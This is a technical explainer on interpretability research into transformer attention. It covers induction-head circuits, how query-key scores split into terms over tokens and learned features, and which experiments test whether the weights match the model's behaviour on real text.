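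To find out what the heads use instead, they split the attention score into terms, much as we did with the 169 terms. The residual stream was 512 wide, and each layer had 16 heads of width 32. For this analysis, they replaced the variable scale in layer normalization with a constant so that the terms would add up without a text-dependent correction, then trained the models briefly to recover. The two-layer models predicted text as well as before, but their induction was somewhat weaker.

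In every induction head they selected, across six models, the largest term was one in which the same first-layer head supplied both the query and the key. This term reached between 2.7 and 8.3, while every other term stayed below 2.4. If $g$ is that first-layer head, the relevant token-by-token matrix is

$$P_{gg} = W_E^T\, (W_{OV}^g)^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^g\, W_E.$$

$g$ is a previous-token head for some induction heads and a next-token head for others. A masked diffusion model can have next-token heads because it attends to text on both sides of a token.

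In a next-token model, a diagonal in this matrix makes the final "a" in "x a b c x a" attend to the earlier "a" instead of to "b", which is one position too early. But if a mask hides the final "a" and the model has to restore it, the earlier "a" is the right token to attend to.

A diagonal may also be easier to form in $P_{gg}$ than in $M$. In $M$, the query uses a token's original embedding and the key uses a transformed one, so $W_{QK}$ has to undo the transformation. In $P_{gg}$, both sides have been through the same OV matrix. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ were equal, every diagonal entry of $P_{gg}$ would be the squared length of a vector, so none could be negative.

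A term that is large at the correct position may be just as large elsewhere, but here the evidence from deleting heads supports the reading. Catruna and Radoi measured induction by how much a repeat increases the log-probability of the correct token, in nats, where one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. They then replaced the output of one first-layer head at a time with its average:

| | Two layers | Three layers |
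|---|---|---|
| Induction score, source before the mask | 3.5–3.9 | 4.5–4.7 |
| Drop without the main previous-token head | 2.1–2.5 | 3.0–3.3 |
| Drop without the main next-token head | 1.6–2.1 | 2.2–3.3 |
| Attention of the induction heads to the source token | 25–56% | 44–70% |

In another test, the two routes supported different answers. One earlier passage matched only the token to the left of the mask, and a second passage matched only the token to the right. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer from the passage that matched on the right, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards the other answer.

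In some heads, the largest term probably isn't enough to explain the attention by itself. If all other positions scored the same, one position among 512 would need a score about 5.1 above the rest to get 25% of the attention, and about 7.1 to get 70%. A term of 2.7 is well below both. Some of the difference may come from weaker first-layer heads that attend two positions away. When only the tokens directly beside the mask matched the source, the induction score was 2.28 nats, and when the next token on each side also matched, it rose to 4.29.

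The paper's heat map of tokens shows a different matrix, the OV circuit. It covers 26 randomly chosen tokens and looks diagonal, because attending to a token tended to raise the prediction of that same token. Over the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, however, attending to a token raised its own score more than any other token's in only about one case in five, so a small sample can make a matrix look more diagonal than it is.

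## Does the reading survive in larger models?

Most language models in use have layer normalization, MLP layers and dozens of attention layers, each of which breaks a step in the derivation of $M$. Each problem can be partly fixed, but the fixes rely more and more on running the model on text.

### Layer normalization leaves one scale per position

Before a head reads a vector, layer normalization subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Everything except the division works the same way for every vector, so we can fold it into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in advance. That leaves one number per position. If $c^{(r)}_{ij}$ is the value of term $r$ computed with the folded weights, and we leave biases aside, the score is

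$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} \sum_r c^{(r)}_{ij}.$$

Every term at a given key position has the same divisor, so the terms' ranking and their shares of the score don't change.

Comparisons between key positions do change. Suppose $\sigma_i$ is 1 and the terms add up to 6 at a matching position and 5 at another. If both positions have a key scale of 1, the match gets 2.7 times as much attention as the other position. If the match's key scale is 1.5 instead, its score falls to 4 and it gets only 0.37 times as much.

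This also affects the centring of rows. Adding a constant $c$ to row "a" of $M$ used to raise the score of every key position equally, but now it adds $c/(\sigma_i \sigma_j)$. With $c = 10$, a query scale of 1, and key scales of 1 and 1.25, the scores rise by 10 and 8. A large positive row mean is therefore a real preference for positions with small scales, so we should record the mean before subtracting it.

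A more drastic remedy is to remove the normalization. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed it gradually from GPT-2 Small while training the model on 500 million more tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends the procedure to the rest of the GPT-2 family, up to GPT-2 XL, and replaces each normalization layer with a fixed linear transformation. The scores of such a model split exactly into terms. But its internals are only similar to the original model's, so a diagonal found there still needs checking in the original.

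### What a token looks like after the first MLP layer

MLP layers are a bigger obstacle because they change how the residual stream represents a token before most heads read it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) deleted the token embedding from GPT-2 Small's residual stream just after the first MLP layer added its output. The average loss over 3,000 documents fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers evidently identify tokens mainly from the first MLP layer's output. A matrix built from $W_E$ is therefore based on directions that later heads barely use, so a missing diagonal is only weak evidence against matching.

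Their remedy is the *effective embedding*. They pass each token's embedding through the first MLP layer by itself, with attention switched off, and use the output in place of the embedding. The MLP layer is nonlinear, but with one token at a time it amounts to a lookup table. If we call this table $E$, the K-composition matrix becomes

$$M_{\text{eff}} = E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, E.$$

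$E$ has the same shape as $W_E$, so the rank is still at most 64 and the factored calculations still work. If the earlier head is in the first layer, the right-hand factor stays $W_E$, because that head reads its input before the first MLP layer runs.

McDougall and colleagues used this table to analyse a head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. When earlier layers already predict a word that has occurred in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the probability of a second "love". This is copy suppression. The head compares the token that the model is about to predict with the token at the key position, so the left factor of its matrix is $W_U$, the unembedding, which turns the final residual stream into logits:

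$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, E.$$

The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of the vocabulary. A head only 64 dimensions wide can therefore have a dominant diagonal over about 50,000 tokens, as the calculation with random vectors suggested. The diagonal was much weaker with effective embeddings on both sides, so the head doesn't simply match any two similar vectors.

They also computed a composed matrix, $E^T (W_{OV}^g)^T W_{QK}\, E$, where $g$ is a head that copies names. This is the query-side term $N_g$ with $E$ in place of $W_E$. Some later heads attend to a name because $g$ has copied it, and others avoid such a name. The matrix separated these two groups on the 141 names in the vocabulary. However, they ranked each diagonal entry within its column, not its row.

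In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used the effective embedding to read OV circuits. They found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. A single-token table can therefore still describe part of what a head writes in models of that size. But their test is lenient, because for "Monday" the output for "Tuesday" only has to exceed the outputs for the other six days, not those for the whole vocabulary.

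On real text, the effective embedding captures only part of what a head reads. McDougall and colleagues took cases where the copy-suppression head was most useful and picked the two tokens it attended to most in each, apart from the start token. They then kept only the part of the head's key input that lay along the effective embedding. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21 before this change, and the median change was a drop of 0.09.

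A better table comes from running the model with attention limited to the current token and the start token, and saving the residual stream just before the head in question. The table then includes the output of the later MLP layers as well as the first. With this table, the median drop was 0.06.

More recent work replaces tokens with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared these features with the token embeddings in three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that respond to a coherent group of input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. In two Gemma-2 models, they were common in the first and last layers and rarer in between. Features contributed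 most to the next layer's attention around the middle of the models. Token-by-token matrices may therefore describe attention worst where it depends most on these features.

### Too many routes to expand

In the two-layer model, each side of the score had 13 parts. In a deeper model, information can pass through a chain of heads, because at each earlier layer it can either bypass the heads or go through one of 12. A head in the sixth layer therefore has $13^5$, or 371,293, routes on each side. Pairing them gives about 138 billion terms, even without MLP layers. The weighted trace that Olsson and colleagues used adds up only the routes that pass through a single earlier head on the key side.

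We can stop the count from growing by treating each component's output as one part, without tracing where it came from. A head in the sixth layer then has 66 parts on each side (the embedding, 60 heads and five MLP layers), which gives 4,356 terms. But a fifth-layer head's output can contain many kinds of information, so knowing which head supplied a part no longer tells us which token it concerns.

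Induction may also be spread over several heads and layers. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained dictionaries on an 18-layer model and describe their results as preliminary. When they allowed each feature to move through only one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. A single dictionary trained on layers 4 and 10, which held the clearest induction heads, needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. If a group of heads performs induction together, the $M$ of any one pair describes only part of the behaviour.

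### A matrix over features instead of tokens

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid the long routes by expanding the score over features at the head's own input. They call the result QK attributions. The method has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. The vector at position $j$ becomes $\sum_g a_{jg} v_g$ plus a bias and an error, where $v_g$ is the direction of feature $g$ and $a_{jg}$ is how active it is.
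2. Put these sums into the score and multiply out.
3. List the resulting terms by size, with a description of the two features in each.

Leaving out the terms that involve the bias or the error, we get

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{f,g} a_{if}\, a_{jg}\, F[f,g], \qquad F[f,g] = v_f^T\, W_{QK}\, v_g.$$

$F$ has the form of the direct-path matrix $D$, with features in place of token embeddings. It also contains $M$ as a special case, since $F[f,g]$ equals $M[a,b]$ when $v_f$ is $W_E t_a$ and $v_g$ is $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E t_b$, the previous-token head's output after reading "b". In $F$, that output is represented by a feature such as "the last token was b". A match between "b" and "the last token was b" involves two different features, so it no longer lies on the diagonal, and we have to find the matching pairs by reading the feature descriptions.

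If the model applies layer normalization, Kamath and colleagues first pass the feature vectors through a linear approximation of it. In models with rotary position embeddings, the matrix between the features must also vary with the distance between tokens.

To find which heads to examine, they compute how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next. They do this one layer at a time, so each connection passes through at most one head. The drawback is that the connections through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

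### "Aunt Mary Sue" and "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. In one prompt, the writer loves visiting Aunt Mary Sue, and the text later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". The heads responsible attend to "Sue" for at least two reasons:

| Feature at the query | Key feature: token after "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
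|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| name of an aunt or uncle | weak | strong |

The upper left entry is the kind of match $M$ describes, between the current token and the token before the key position. The lower right entry matches a category and would apply to any aunt's name.

The weak cross terms indicate that the two interactions are separate. If a single direction produced every entry, the table would have rank 1, and the product of the cross terms would equal the product of the strong entries. For example, if both strong entries were 4, the product of the cross terms would have to be 16. Kamath and colleagues add that even this picture is greatly simplified. The heads also favour names in general, whatever the query.

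The other prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Matching "Aunt" with the token before "Sally" would be enough to find the answer. But the heads that carried "Sally" forward seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by scaling down the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally". They changed it only where it entered the attention scores of the chosen heads, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and left the information those heads copied unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature is necessary here, but it doesn't show how much a plain token match contributes.

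The earlier step also looked different from the two-layer case. The heads that carried the information that the previous token was "Aunt" to the "Sally" position had high attention scores because a first name at the query matched a title at the key. In the two-layer case, $A$ was nearly the same for every text, but if these heads depend on titles and names, $A$ changes with the text and a large entry of $M$ may have no effect. Kamath and colleagues ignored positional information in this analysis, however, so the heads may have used position too.

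They also note that a list of terms explains the score at one pair of positions, while attention depends on the competing positions too, and that the method doesn't pick out important inhibitory terms automatically. The part of the vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct can also hide the cause of a feature, as it did when they tried to trace how the model recognizes a correct multiple-choice answer.

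### Dictionaries fitted to attention, and signals found without one

An ordinary autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole residual stream, including much that a given head ignores, whereas *bilinear* dictionaries reconstruct only what affects attention. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes two such dictionaries of 2,400 features each, one for queries and one for keys, trained to reproduce the attention patterns of a layer in GPT-2 Small. A second round of training removed every pair of features not needed to reproduce those patterns, leaving only 25,000–51,000 of about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head. These counts overstate how sparse the connections are, because 80–95% of the features had stopped activating. Among the features that still activated, training removed about 80–90% of the combinations.

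The second round was necessary because the largest entries in the raw matrix of feature pairs can be misleading. An entry doesn't account for how active the two features usually are, and it can be large for two features that never occur in the same text. The model may even represent such features close together, which saves space without causing interference.

Jermyn and colleagues instead built the diagonal into the method by letting query feature number $k$ interact only with key feature number $k$. In almost every version, about a thousand features that performed induction accounted for nearly all of the attention the method reproduced. Many matched categories broader than a single token, such as surnames or syllables inside words that start with C or K. But with one direction per feature, the method couldn't reproduce the model's attention accurately with a reasonably small number of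 active features. One possible reason is that matching involves many dimensions, as the failure to find one dominant K-composition component in GPT-2 Small also suggested.

Franco and colleagues traced name completion in GPT-2 Small with ACC++, a method that needs no dictionary. The method removes pieces that they call *signals*, most of which used a single singular direction of $W_{QK}$. In Gemma-2 2B, the average number of connections on the name-completion task fell from 7,086 with the earlier version of the method to 215 with ACC++. For models with rotary embeddings, ACC++ applies the rotation to the vectors, so it doesn't need a separate matrix for each distance.

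To interpret a signal, Franco and colleagues asked a language model to describe the texts where the signal was strongest, then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The largest model had the lowest share, but the three also differ in architecture and training, so this isn't clear evidence that size lowers the share.

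| | QK attributions | Bilinear dictionaries | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the score | pairs of residual-stream features | pairs of query and key features | a component's output along one direction |
| Extra training | autoencoder at each layer | two dictionaries and a mask per layer | none |
| Result holds for | one prompt | one layer, over the training text | one prompt |
| Models examined | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2 2B, mGPT |
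| Main gap | competition between positions | many features remain opaque | how an MLP layer produced a signal |

QK attributions are the most similar to reading $M$, because $F$ is a fixed matrix that we can read before choosing a text. ACC++ is the easiest to apply to a new model. But neither method gives a single summary like the top-entry share, because the relevant pairs depend on the text.

### What the weights could do and what they do

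The main objection to reading $M$ in a large model is that a matrix over all tokens shows what the weights could do, but real text may use only a small part of it. For example, the copy-suppression head's diagonal entry was the largest in over 95% of rows. But when McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention on real text, using only the part of the query that predicted the token at each key position, they recovered 25% of its effect on the model's output. They raised this to 61% by including similar tokens and fitting a scale and a bias for each token.

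The reading of the same head's OV circuit held up better. In the weights, 84.7% of tokens were among the ten that the head suppressed most when it attended to them. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, the figure was 78.2%. This difference between the two circuits is plausible because the head's output is linear in what it reads at each position, while its attention to a position depends on two vectors and on the scores of the other positions.

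The 84.7% figure also weights rare and common tokens equally, and many of the tokens the head didn't suppress were function words such as "of", "the" and "to".

However, no test set contains more than a small fraction of the 2.5 billion token pairs, and behaviour on a narrow test can suggest the wrong mechanism. On the task with two names, the copy-suppression head lowers the probability of the correct name. On repeated random tokens, it had the highest "anti-induction" score in GPT-2 Small, meaning that it suppressed the token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. Someone who ran only one of these tests would describe the head as specific to names or as an induction head in reverse. The matrix over the vocabulary supports the explanation that the head suppresses a token the model is about to repeat, which accounts for both results.

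The signs of the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ also agreed with the behaviour of some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model has to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" if the colour fits and others if it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues report that the eigenvalues are mostly positive in the first group and mostly negative in the second. This supports using eigenvalue signs in large models, but it is not evidence that $M$ has a diagonal there, because these heads compare properties rather than match repeated tokens.

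Both kinds of evidence are needed, because the weights are better for finding candidates, including cases nobody thought to test, while causal experiments are better for showing whether a candidate matters on real text.

### Experiments that connect the two

The most direct check uses $M_{\text{eff}}$ to predict a change in score. Let the current token be "a" and let the token before key position $j$ also be "a". We replace the previous-token head's output at $j$ with the output it would have written if that token had been "b", and change only the induction head's key. The predicted drop in the score is

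$$\frac{A_{j,j-1}\,\big(M_{\text{eff}}[a,a] - M_{\text{eff}}[a,b]\big)}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j\, \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

with the scales held at their original values and included only once. If the two entries are 80 and 16, the attention weight is 0.9, both scales are 1.2 and the head width is 64, the prediction is a drop of 5. The actual drop also includes the effect of everything else in the query. Comparing the two over many pairs of tokens therefore measures how much of the match $M_{\text{eff}}$ accounts for. We should choose some pairs from real text and others from surprising entries of the matrix, since those test the claim that weights reveal behaviour beyond the test set.

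A second check keeps only the proposed mechanism and removes everything else the head does. Causal scrubbing is one version. McDougall and colleagues used another, which kept only the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted, and only the part of that output that suppressed those tokens. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. But each restriction, applied alone, also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so a high percentage is hard to interpret without results for unrelated heads.

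Controls matter just as much when we remove or swap a direction. Liu and Deng switched off features whose weights linked them to particular output tokens, and compared the effect with that of switching off a feature of the same size from the same layer. The linked feature changed the predicted token's logit more in 88–100% of pairs. The experiment did not test attention scores, but the same design would work for them.

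In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare two keys for each query, one that shares a chosen feature with the query and one that doesn't, with everything else equal. They average the products $q k^T$ over many examples of each kind and subtract one average from the other. The singular vectors of the difference give the directions that carry the match. In small trained heads, swapping two keys' coordinates along all the recovered directions moved all the attention from one position to the other. Swapping their coordinates in random subspaces, as a control, moved much less.

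For an induction head, the first key would come after a copy of the current token and the second after a different token. If swapping the directions recovered from text moves the attention, and $M_{\text{eff}}$ uses the same directions, the weights and the behaviour both support the same mechanism. In narrow heads, the method recovered the correct number of directions only when the features fitted into the head without sharing dimensions.

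Other heads can also hide the effect of any of these changes. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all the other heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, they needed fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. We should therefore run each experiment once with the other heads' attention fixed, to measure the head's own contribution, and once without fixing it, to measure how much the model depends on that head.
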